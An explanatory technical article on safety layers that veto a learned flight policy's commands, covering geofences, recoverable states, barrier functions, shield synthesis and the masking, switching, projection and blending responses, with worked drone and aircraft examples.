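# Safety layers that veto a learned policy's actions: geofences and minimum separation

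## The learned policy and the safety layer between it and the aircraft

A safety layer is a controller that sits between an autopilot and the aircraft it flies. It checks each command before it takes effect, and blocks or changes any that would break a rule. Engineers have worked on such layers since the 1980s, at first to protect human pilots from their own mistakes. Much of the current interest comes from a newer kind of pilot, the learned policy. This is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into proposed actions and whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions.

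The two most important rules here for drones and aircraft are geofences and minimum separation. A geofence is a boundary in space that a vehicle must stay inside (keep-in) or outside (keep-out). Minimum separation is the smallest distance allowed between two aircraft. A learned policy may follow both rules for thousands of flights and then, in a rare combination of wind and traffic, choose an action that breaks one. A veto is the safety layer's decision not to let such an action go ahead as proposed.

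### Why a penalty does not rule out a crossing

Most policies of this kind come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. In the standard set-up, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe it, time runs in steps. At each step the learning program receives an observation (for a drone: position, speed, wind, the whereabouts of other aircraft) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that leads from observation to action, and training adjusts it to make the expected return as large as possible. The return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

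$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

The obvious way to teach a policy about a fence is to subtract points for crossing it. Suppose a drone earns one point for every second it saves and loses 1,000 points for crossing the fence, and cutting a corner close to the fence saves two seconds. Ignoring discounting, cutting the corner raises the expected score whenever the chance of a gust pushing the drone across is below 1 in 500. A policy that crosses once in 600 flights therefore scores better than one that takes the long way round, and training that works perfectly will select it. A penalty of 100,000 points moves the threshold to 1 in 50,000. No finite penalty moves it to zero, and a very large one may train the drone to stay on the ground.

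*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a limit on expected, or average, cost from a limit on the probability of an event and from a rule for every flight. A planner can meet the limit on average cost and still permit a few severe violations, but a geofence must hold on every flight. Real training also falls short of the ideal case, because the network has practised on a finite number of flights and may have had almost no experience of rare gusts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety layers, adds that safety penalties are hard to weight properly and can disrupt performance in unintended ways.

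### One control cycle

For example, a delivery drone might cross a suburb with a keep-out zone over a school while a helicopter works nearby. In this example, the drone's control cycle runs ten times a second.

The drone's sensors and radio provide estimates of its position and speed and of the helicopter's position. The policy uses these to compute a velocity command of twelve metres a second, on a heading that would cross a corner of the school zone. Hobbs and colleagues call this command the desired input, $u_{\text{des}}$. It goes to the safety layer instead of to the motors.

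The layer holds a map of the fence and its own estimate of the drone's state. It computes where the proposed velocity would take the drone, compares the result with the fence and then with the helicopter's likely path, and checks that a simple backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover, would still work from there. In this case the proposed heading fails the fence check. The layer substitutes the nearest command that passes, perhaps the same speed turned eight degrees to the left, and sends that as the actual input, $u_{\text{act}}$. The drone moves, and the next cycle starts with a new observation. If the proposal had passed every check, $u_{\text{act}}$ would have equalled $u_{\text{des}}$ and the layer would have had no effect on the flight.

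Hobbs and colleagues define the safety layer as a function that takes a state and a desired input and returns an actual input. Its first aim is to keep the rules, and its second is to stay as close to the desired input as the rules permit. The layer needs only the desired input from the policy, so the same layer can supervise a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a person with a joystick.

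Safety layers differ in how strongly they intervene and when. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a simulated six-rotor drone inside a geofence. The only alternative to the autopilot was to cut the thrust and open a parachute, which could be done once per flight. A gentler layer can mix the proposed command with a safe one in varying proportions. A layer can also act before the policy chooses. In one of the two versions that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the layer gives the policy a list of permitted actions at each step, and the policy picks from the list. The other version corrects the action after the choice, as in the drone example, and has the advantage of working with a policy that is already trained.

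### Where the idea came from

The Simplex architecture illustrates the reasoning behind safety layers most clearly. It grew out of work in the 1990s on how to add new software to running industrial and military systems without risking a breakdown. Lui Sha set out the principle in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes the design as a switch between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, and more generally as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

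In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a programmer with two sorting programs, one slow but proven correct and the other fast but too complicated to prove correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

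Anyone can check a sorted list before using it, but it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still handle the state that follows the command. It blocks commands that might lead to a state the simple controller couldn't handle, and gives the rest what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt". Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software was new and elaborate, while its secondary controller was derived from the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The new software was meant to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws could stabilise.

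Military aviation developed a similar design to protect human pilots. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of the ground, and an aircraft that can fly its own escape manoeuvre saves them. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* traces NASA's part in this work from an experimental F-16 programme in the 1980s to small drones in the 2010s. The best-known product is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014. By 2017 NASA was test-flying a drone with separate monitors for the geofence and for collision with the ground. Skoog's slides depict the step from pilots to autonomy as a "complex system" with a "deterministic safety net" around it.

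*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a more modern layer on the same aircraft type, a modified F-16. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, the layer enforced limits on g-force and altitude and a geofence, separately and in combination. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, smoothly giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, until the backup has full control. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the layer kept the aircraft within them every time. This is strong evidence that such a layer works on a full-size aircraft at speed. But a human pilot was at the controls in all fourteen scenarios. Applying the result to a learned policy assumes that the layer works the same way wherever commands come from, which is plausible, but the flights did not test it.

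Shields for reinforcement learning came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Bloem and colleagues first proposed attaching an automatically constructed "shield" to a system to enforce its safety rules while it runs, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method builds a game from a coarse model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen. The environment determines what happens next, the controller chooses an action, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. Solving the game in advance gives the set of states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to keep the system within that set.

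The worked example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, there may be no outflow, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. Even this toy problem produced a game with 602 states. The proof that the shield works applies only while the real tank behaves as the model allows; otherwise, the game counts as won and the guarantee lapses.

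### Three names for one arrangement

Because of these histories, the field has several names for this layer. "Shield" is the usual term in formal methods and much of reinforcement learning. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses it for a mechanism that treats the policy as a black box and overrides it only when a violation would otherwise follow. Control theorists and roboticists say "safety filter", which *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on computer assistance for racing drivers, defines as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failure. The aerospace term is "run-time assurance", which is common among people who have to get aircraft certified.

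"Safety layer" covers shields, safety filters and run-time assurance, whose definitions are close to interchangeable. Singletary and colleagues apply both "safety filter" and "run-time assurance" to their F-16 system, and the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has one term in its title and the other in its subtitle. The tutorial also lists "sandboxing", "active safety" and "conflict resolution" as aliases, and notes that people in different fields have reinvented the idea independently. The three terms differ in emphasis. Work on shields tends to start from logical rules and a finite set of actions, work on filters from continuous quantities such as speed and turn rate, and work on run-time assurance from the whole installation, including the switch and the health of the sensors.

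### The argument for a safety layer

To verify a system is to show that it meets its requirements. With that word in hand, the case for a safety layer is short:

1. The learned policy is too complex to verify.
2. The safety layer is simple enough to verify.
3. The safety layer has the last word on every command.
4. So the aircraft as a whole is as safe as the safety layer, whatever the policy proposes.

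*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, explains why neural networks are hard to certify. Airborne software must do what its requirements state and nothing else, and engineers normally show this by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network because its behaviour depends on numbers produced by training. Cofer's team demonstrated a remedy on an aircraft that used a camera to help it taxi. They deliberately trained the network on morning images only and ran it at four in the afternoon. Conventional monitors using satellite navigation, inertial sensors and simple image processing intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Unlike the F-16 flights, this demonstration used a learned component, but stopping on a taxiway is among the easiest backup manoeuvres.

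Hobbs and colleagues argue that the safety layer can be simple because a safety check can ignore performance. Verifying the layer gets no harder as the policy grows, and doesn't have to start again when someone retrains the policy. Lazarus and colleagues accepted a less powerful switch to keep it simple. They designed the switch with reinforcement learning but restricted it to weighted sums of a few quantities, such as velocity, wind and distance to the fence, because a neural network in the switch would have brought back the verification problem it was meant to solve.

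Placing a safety layer between the policy and the aircraft does not guarantee that it can override the policy. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it keeps working under every fault the designers have assumed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, adds that a filter needs recent enough estimates of the vehicle's state and a feasible alternative to the command it rejects.

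Even if all this holds, "safe" means only that the vehicle obeys the rules written into the layer. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a layer should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it. They say that if a simple controller could do the whole job, the designer should use that and leave the layer out.

Most of the difficulties with safety layers cast doubt on the claim that the layer is simple enough to verify. A command that looks harmless now may leave the aircraft with no safe action a few seconds later, so the check has to look ahead. Minimum separation is harder to check than a fixed geofence because the layer must also predict how the other aircraft will move. A simple check will be unable to decide some cases, and the designer must choose whether to allow those actions. Even verified logic gives wrong answers when the sensors report wrong positions.

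The claim that the safety layer has the last word is hard to sustain when two aircraft, or two rules in one aircraft, each hold a veto and nothing determines which gives way. Training complicates the claim that the layer works "whatever the policy proposes", because a policy that learns with a layer correcting it may come to depend on the corrections, and would then contribute little safety of its own if the layer failed. The argument also assumes verification that may not have been done. On one slide, Cofer left open whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component they guard.

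## What a veto has to check: whether a way back to safety remains

The obvious check for a geofence is whether the drone's next position lies inside it. A short calculation shows why this fails. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a fence at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 50 \text{ m}$$

A braking command takes half a second to have any effect, and the drone covers another 10 m in that time. Its position estimate may be wrong by 5 m. To be sure of stopping inside the fence, the drone needs the command by the time it is 65 m away.

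In this example, a safety layer predicts the drone's position one second ahead and repeats the check ten times a second. At 21 m from the fence, the predicted position is 1 m inside, so the action passes. A tenth of a second later, the drone is 19 m away and the predicted position is outside, so the layer orders full braking. The drone travels another 10 m before braking starts, crosses the fence at about 18 m/s and stops 41 m beyond it. The layer approved only positions inside the fence, but it ordered braking too late for the drone to stop there.

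Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. A lookahead of 3.25 s would cover the 65 m at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s the drone needs 132.5 m, or 4.4 s of flight. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy system to show that a longer lookahead can still fail. The system can wait safely in its starting state, or move to a state that is still legal but from which every action leads to a violation. A one-step check approves the move. A longer lookahead fails in the same way if there are more legal states before the violation. In the paper's simulations of vehicles following a leader, switches that relied on such a lookahead sometimes broke the safety rule.

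### Recoverable states

A state is legal if it satisfies every rule now, and recoverable if at least one available manoeuvre would keep every rule satisfied from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is legal, but no manoeuvre can prevent the crash. The drone at 21 m is also in a legal but unrecoverable state.

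Control theory expresses this idea through invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the vehicle, once in the set, never leaves it. A set is control invariant if some controller could make it forward invariant within the vehicle's limits on thrust and turning. The largest control invariant set whose states all obey the rules is the viability kernel, which contains exactly the recoverable states. For a drone that brakes without delay and knows its position exactly, the kernel consists of all states at least $v^2/(2a)$ from the fence.

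The layer should therefore check whether the state after the proposed action would still be recoverable. Miller and colleagues prove that this check is enough to keep the vehicle in legal states. Their proof uses a set $R$ of legal states that the backup manoeuvre never leaves, and the vehicle starts inside it. At each step, the layer passes the policy's action only if the next state is in $R$. Otherwise it runs the backup, which keeps the vehicle in $R$ by definition. The vehicle is therefore still in $R$ at the next step, and so at every later one, whatever the policy proposes.

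Which actions the layer vetoes depends on the backup. Suppose its only backup were a level turn, with the same 4 m/s² acting sideways. The radius of that turn is $v^2/a$, or 100 m at 20 m/s, which is twice the stopping distance. The layer would therefore veto actions by a drone 80 m from the fence, even though the drone could easily brake in time. Miller and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the untrusted controller could run forever without breaking a rule. Because the backup would fail from one of the states this controller passes through, the layer never lets the controller act, so the vehicle stays safe but gets no benefit from its better controller.

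### Solving a game on a grid

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, describe a tool that computes recoverable states automatically. It divides the range of possible states into rectangular cells. For the fence approach, one cell might hold every state between 60 and 65 m from the fence and between 20 and 21 m/s. The tool then solves a safety game of the kind that produced the water-tank shield. It starts with every cell that lies wholly within the rules and removes each cell from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining cell. Each removal can leave other cells without a way out, so the tool repeats the step until nothing changes:

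$$C_{k+1} = \{\, c \in C_k : \text{some action leads from } c \text{ only to cells in } C_k \,\}$$

The fence is a good example if time runs in one-second steps and we ignore delay and position error. A drone braking fully from 20 m/s covers 18 m in the first second, then 14, 10, 6 and 2 m. The first round removes every state at 20 m/s that is less than 18 m from the fence, because even full braking would take the drone across within a second. The second round removes every state at 20 m/s closer than 32 m, because full braking from there leads to a state at 16 m/s that the first round removed. Later rounds move the limit to 42 m, 48 m and finally 50 m, where it stays. This is the drone's stopping distance, and solving the game gives it without using the stopping-distance formula.

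The result is a table of allowed actions for each remaining cell. In flight, the layer only has to look up the current cell, so nearly all the computation happens beforehand. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 divisions for each quantity, distance and speed need 10,000 cells, while position and velocity in three dimensions need a trillion. Larger cells save memory but make the layer more cautious, because it can allow an action in a cell only if the action is safe from every state in that cell. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a coarse grid is rarely good enough and a fine one usually takes too much computation. In the paper's three case studies, changing the coordinates beat the standard method by several orders of magnitude. In the fence example,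 one could replace the distance to the fence with the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The curved edge of the recoverable set would then become a straight line, which fits a grid exactly.

The guarantee also requires a complete list of the cells that each action can lead to. For complicated vehicles nobody can compute this list exactly, so Uppaal Coshy runs simulations from sample points in each cell. If the samples miss an outcome, the table may allow an action it should forbid. Users can make this less likely by running more simulations, and they can test the finished shield statistically, but neither step proves that the shield is safe.

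In gusty wind there may be no action that is certain to be safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute a risk for each action $a$ in each state $s$ instead:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p(s')$ is the probability of eventually breaking the rule from $s'$ if every later action is the best available. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky one. Their code example uses a threshold of 5 per cent over 15 steps. That would be far too high for a school's keep-out zone, particularly because this type of shield judges each decision on its own. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe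 Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it ignores the risk already taken on the way to the current state. The total risk of a flight can therefore be large even if the risk of each action is within the threshold.

Someone also has to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer consider this the main remaining obstacle, because it takes experience with a specialised modelling language and a good sense of which details matter for safety. Part of the model can be learned. The adaptive method estimates the probabilities while the policy trains, but it must be given in advance which states can follow which. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) does not require that knowledge, although it assumes a particular mathematical form for the vehicle's behaviour. Its method works backwards from the last step, using recorded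 transitions to estimate the states from which the vehicle can stay safe for $N$ steps with high probability. The proof assumes that the set is chosen in advance and that data are collected independently for each step, so it does not cover reusing the same data to search for the set and update it during operation, as a practical system would.

### A barrier condition

A barrier function avoids the grid. It is a number $h$, computed from the state, that is positive when a rule is met with margin, zero at the limit and negative in breach. The layer then requires that

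$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant (unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning). The margin may shrink, but at a rate no greater than $\gamma$ times its current size. It therefore never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. For a controller that works in steps, the condition becomes $h(\text{next}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now})$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so each step may use up at most that fraction of the remaining margin.

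The difficulty is choosing $h$. The distance to the fence, $d$, seems natural, but it repeats the mistake of the one-second check. Its rate of change is $-v$ however hard the drone brakes at that instant, so the condition places no limit on the braking command. As *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) explains, a barrier constraint is not valid if the term that contains the command vanishes from it. A better choice is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

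$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the drone brakes at $b$, its distance to the fence shrinks by $v$ metres a second while its stopping distance shrinks by $vb/a$. The barrier condition then gives the least braking that the layer can accept:

$$b \geq a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right)$$

Far from the fence, the right-hand side is negative and the policy can take any action. At $h = 0$, the right-hand side equals $a$, the drone's maximum braking. The condition never requires more braking than the drone can produce, so $h$ is a valid barrier. The designer has to establish the same property for every state in the set, which *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes as especially difficult for complex systems with limited inputs.

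Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, use the same idea to keep one spacecraft near another. Their barrier is $\sqrt{2ad} - v$, where $\sqrt{2ad}$ is the highest speed from which the craft could still stop in time and $v$ is its actual speed. They enforce six barriers at once, including speed limits and a barrier against collision.

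The stopping-distance barrier assumes that the vehicle can brake fully at once, which a quadrotor can't do. It has to tilt before it can slow down, because its rotors push only along its own axis. In *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, Shi, Wen and Liu (2026) calculated that if the thrust points straight at the obstacle, the barrier approves unrecoverable states in a band $\pi v/(2\omega)$ wide, where $v$ is the quadrotor's speed and $\omega$ is the fastest rate at which it can rotate. For their simulated quadrotor, with $\omega$ = 3.05 radians a second, the band is 2.6 m wide at 5 m/s, and the formula gives about 10 m at 20 m/s. In the more ordinary case of a drone leaning 30 degrees towards the fence, their formula for other angles gives a band about 3.4 m wide at 20 m/s.

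In a comparison of controllers over 550 simulated flights, the stopping-distance barrier failed in 15 and 25 per cent of flights in the two scenarios that entered the band. The paper's own barrier, which also takes account of the last thrust command, completed every scenario. The half-second delay in the 65 m example is nearly long enough for the paper's worst case, in which the thrust takes 0.51 s to turn far enough to begin slowing the drone. But if tilting takes up the whole delay, no time is left for sensing and computing, so an engineer who relies on a stopping formula needs to know what its delay term already covers.

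### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

For many vehicles nobody can write down a valid barrier. The backup-set method gets round this by simulating the backup manoeuvre in every control cycle. It needs a small set of states that the backup manoeuvre is known never to leave. For a drone, this could be a hover inside the fence. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding pattern. Singletary and colleagues define the resulting barrier as

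$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\; \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \right\}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state that the vehicle would reach if it started the backup now, from state $x$, and continued for $\theta$ seconds.
- $\min h(\varphi_b(\theta,x))$ is the smallest margin at any time during the manoeuvre. If it is positive, the manoeuvre breaks no rule on the way.
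- $h_b(\varphi_b(T,x))$ tests whether the vehicle has reached the backup set by the end of the simulation, at time $T$. If it has, the vehicle can stay there indefinitely, so a simulation of a few seconds is enough to show that it is safe from then on.
- The outer minimum makes $h_I$ positive only if both tests succeed.

Suppose the drone is 70 m from the fence at 20 m/s. The simulation includes the half-second delay and brings the drone to rest 10 m inside the fence. After allowing 5 m for position error, the margin is 5 m and the state is recoverable. If the simulation ran for only three seconds, the drone would still be moving at 10 m/s at the end, and the layer would treat the state as unsafe because the drone had not reached a hover. A short horizon therefore makes this method too cautious, unlike the one-second check, which was dangerous because it looked only a short way ahead along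 the policy's own path.

The designer has to supply a backup, a small backup set and a model that accurately predicts the backup's behaviour. This is far less work than finding the whole recoverable set, and a change to the map or the vehicle only requires new values in the simulation. However, the method tests the path only at sampled moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them unless the designer adds a margin. It also counts a state as recoverable only if this one backup works from there. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* loosens that restriction by using one controller to bring the vehicle to the backup set and another to keep it there.

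Wind makes a single simulated path of the drone unreliable, so Llanes and Coogan, in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, compute a box that contains every state the drone could reach under any gust within an assumed range. Because simulating thousands of random gusts would take too long on board, they simulate one path of a system with twice as many variables, whose two halves give opposite corners of the box. Their safety layer ran on the onboard computer of a 700-gram quadrotor, where its task was to steer the drone around an obstacle placed on its circular path.

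Dunlap and colleagues timed these methods on a radiation-tolerant processor built for spacecraft. With an explicit barrier formula, the layer typically needed about 0.12 milliseconds per decision. Simulating a 20-second backup took about 5.6 milliseconds with 20 points along the path and 0.55 milliseconds with two. The step-by-step form of the barrier condition typically took between 4 and 15 milliseconds, because the next state's margin is usually a nonlinear function of the command and requires a slower solver. In the worst cases, that solver had not finished when the researchers stopped it after 60 seconds. They expect tuning to help. But the longest delay matters more for a safety layer than the typical one, and a drone that decides ten times a second would miss 600 decisions in 60 seconds.

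### Masking, switching, projecting and blending

All these methods tell the layer when an action is unacceptable. The designer still has to decide what the vehicle will do instead.

*Masking* removes unacceptable actions before the policy chooses, as in one version of the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues. Masking suits a grid-based shield, whose table already lists the allowed actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and comparison of methods, notes that masking needs an efficient way to find a sufficiently large set of safe actions in every state. Finding that set is easy when the policy has only three commands to choose from and harder when it can choose any thrust in any direction.

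*Switching* lets the proposed action through if the next state would be recoverable, and otherwise runs the backup. A latched switch stays with the backup until a release condition is met, such as a complete stop. An unlatched switch returns control to the policy as soon as the policy's action is acceptable again.

*Projection* replaces the proposed action with the nearest acceptable one. The layer finds it by solving

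$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \geq -\gamma h(x)$$

where $u$ ranges over the commands that the vehicle can carry out. For many vehicles $dh/dt$ depends linearly on the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, which has a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, and which standard software solves quickly. Each additional rule adds one constraint.

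*Blending* mixes the policy's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the margin from the backup-set method, and $\beta$ determines how close to the limit the backup takes over. When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the policy flies the vehicle. At the limit, $\lambda$ is one and the backup has full control. Singletary and colleagues chose blending for their F-16 partly to save computation. Blending requires only the value of $h_I$, while projection requires calculating how $h_I$ would respond to a small change in each part of the state, which takes a lot of computation along the whole simulated path for an aircraft model with many variables.

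### The same approach with each response

To compare the four responses, we assume the policy keeps commanding a steady 20 m/s straight at the fence. The layer sets its limit 15 m inside the fence to allow for the delay and the position error. The margin is $h = d - v^2/8$, where $d$ is the distance to that limit, so at 20 m/s it reaches zero 65 m from the fence. The masked policy can only hold speed, brake at 2 m/s² or brake at 4 m/s². The projection uses $\gamma$ = 1 per second and the blend uses $\beta$ = 0.1 per metre. The distances below are calculated from the formulas.

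| Response | Distance from the fence when braking starts | How the braking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | about 67 m | rises to 4 m/s² within a cycle or two |
| Switching | about 67 m | jumps to 4 m/s² |
| Projection | 85 m | rises smoothly to just under 3.9 m/s² |
| Blending | gradual; a tenth of full braking at 87 m | rises smoothly towards 4 m/s² |

In all four cases the drone stops close to the 15 m line. With masking and switching, it flies at full speed until the last safe moment and then brakes as hard as it can. Braking begins at 67 m instead of 65 m because the drone covers 2 m in each cycle, and one more cycle at full speed could take it past the limit. On a grid, the mask would take effect even earlier. With cells 5 m long and 1 m/s wide, a drone at 20 m/s has to meet the requirement for one at 21 m/s, and rounding both position and speed can add about 10 m to the distance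 at which the mask takes effect.

Projection spreads the same stop over about six seconds. The drone brakes at 2.4 m/s² after one second and at 3.3 m/s² after two. A larger $\gamma$ delays braking and makes it sharper. With $\gamma$ = 5, the layer would not intervene until 69 m, and the motion would look much like it does under switching. On this approach, blending produces almost the same curve as projection, with half of full braking at 65 m and nine-tenths at 43 m.

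The differences are greater once the drone has slowed down, because the policy still commands forward motion. An unlatched switch lets the drone accelerate whenever there is a little margin, then brakes it again, so it approaches the line in jerks. A latched switch leaves it hovering. With projection, it creeps towards the line ever more slowly. Blending can also cause repeated corrections, and Singletary and colleagues saw a mild up-and-down motion when their pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

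Suppose next that the drone approaches the fence at a slant. Switching to the braking backup stops the drone completely, including its harmless movement along the fence. Projection brakes only the part of the velocity that points at the fence, so the drone ends up sliding along the boundary. Blending slows movement both toward and along the fence. A masked policy could turn the drone away if its menu includes a turn and the drone is still far enough from the fence to complete it.

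Blending can interfere even when the policy's command is safe. A drone flying parallel to the fence, 10 m inside it, has zero closing speed, so masking, switching and projection all leave its command unchanged. But $\lambda$ depends only on the state, and at a margin of 10 m it is 0.37. The layer therefore applies 37 per cent of full braking, even though the command would not have brought the drone closer to the fence. A larger $\beta$ confines this effect to a narrower strip but makes the takeover more sudden.

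Masking and projection can both fail to find an acceptable action. If none of the available actions is acceptable, a mask needs a fallback rule, such as allowing the least risky one. Projection makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies every constraint, but a gust may push the drone into a state where no command does, or the solver may run out of time. Llanes and Coogan's program sends the backup command when there is no solution, so a layer built on projection still needs a backup manoeuvre that works.

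## Geofences: keeping an aircraft inside or outside a boundary

Most geofences don't move, so a safety layer that enforces one has to predict only the motion of its own aircraft. The room needed to avoid crossing the fence depends on the kind of aircraft. A multirotor can brake to a hover just inside the fence, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, so it has to turn away, and at high speed the turn takes kilometres.

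### Writing a fence as a barrier function

A keep-in fence might surround a farm or a delivery corridor, and a keep-out fence might surround a school or an airport. A floor and a ceiling limit the height. Fence software commonly stores the outline as a polygon and tests whether the aircraft's position is inside it. The test gives only a yes or a no, which *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on geofences for ground vehicles, calls insufficient for predictive intervention. A layer that has to act before the aircraft crosses the boundary needs a measure of the distance to it.

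For a straight wall, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use the signed distance

$$h = \mathbf{n} \cdot (\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_g) - \rho$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the aircraft's position, $\mathbf{p}_g$ is any point on the wall and $\rho$ is a buffer. The vector $\mathbf{n}$ has length one and points at right angles to the wall, into the permitted side. Reversing it swaps the permitted and forbidden sides. For a floor at height $H_{\min}$ the formula reduces to $H - H_{\min}$, and for a ceiling to $H_{\max} - H$.

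An aircraft inside a keep-in fence must respect every wall, so its margin is the smallest of the distances. To stay out of a keep-out zone, it only has to be beyond one of the zone's walls, so the margin is the largest. Suppose a drone flies at 60 m, between a floor at 10 m and a ceiling at 120 m, and the nearest outer wall is 200 m away. A square school zone 100 m wide begins 45 m to the east, and the drone is level with its centre. The signed distances from the zone's four walls are 45, −50, −50 and −145 m, and the largest is 45 m. The overall margin is then

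$$h = \min\{200,\; 50,\; 60,\; 45\} = 45 \text{ m}$$

An L-shaped keep-in area needs both operations. The designer splits it into two rectangles, takes the minimum margin within each, and then takes the larger of the two results. The rectangles must overlap. If they only shared an edge, both margins would be zero there, and the layer would treat that edge as a boundary even though it lies inside the permitted area.

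Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, write a box-shaped fence as

$$h = \min_{i \in \{1,2,3\}} \left( w_i^2 - d_i^2 \right)$$

where $i$ runs over the three directions (east, north and up), $d_i$ is the drone's distance from the centre of the box in that direction and $w_i$ is half the box's width. This $h$ has the right sign everywhere, but it is not a distance. One metre from the wall, it equals 199 in a box 200 m wide and 19 in a box 20 m wide. A designer who blends commands according to $h$ has to retune the blend when the box changes size.

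The minimum also has a kink wherever the nearest wall changes, which is awkward for a layer that needs the slope of $h$. Molnar and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation,

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa h_i}$$

which never exceeds the true minimum and falls below it by at most $(\ln N)/\kappa$. With their settings, three rules and $\kappa$ = 0.007 per metre, the largest shortfall is 157 m. The error is on the safe side, but it costs airspace where several limits meet. Nor does a single formula guarantee that one command can satisfy all the rules at once, since a fence and a nearby aircraft may call for opposite turns. Molnar and colleagues describe the general conditions for a valid combination as an open problem.

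### Aircraft that have to turn

The radius of a level turn is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan \phi}$$

where $V$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and 60° of bank,

$$R = \frac{200^2}{9.81 \times 1.732} \approx 2{,}350 \text{ m}$$

or about 2.4 km. The wings have to produce twice the aircraft's weight, so the pilot feels 2 g. A turn through 180° takes 37 seconds and ends 4.7 km to one side of where it began. The aircraft must also roll into the turn first. At 30° a second, that takes two seconds, during which it flies another 400 m.

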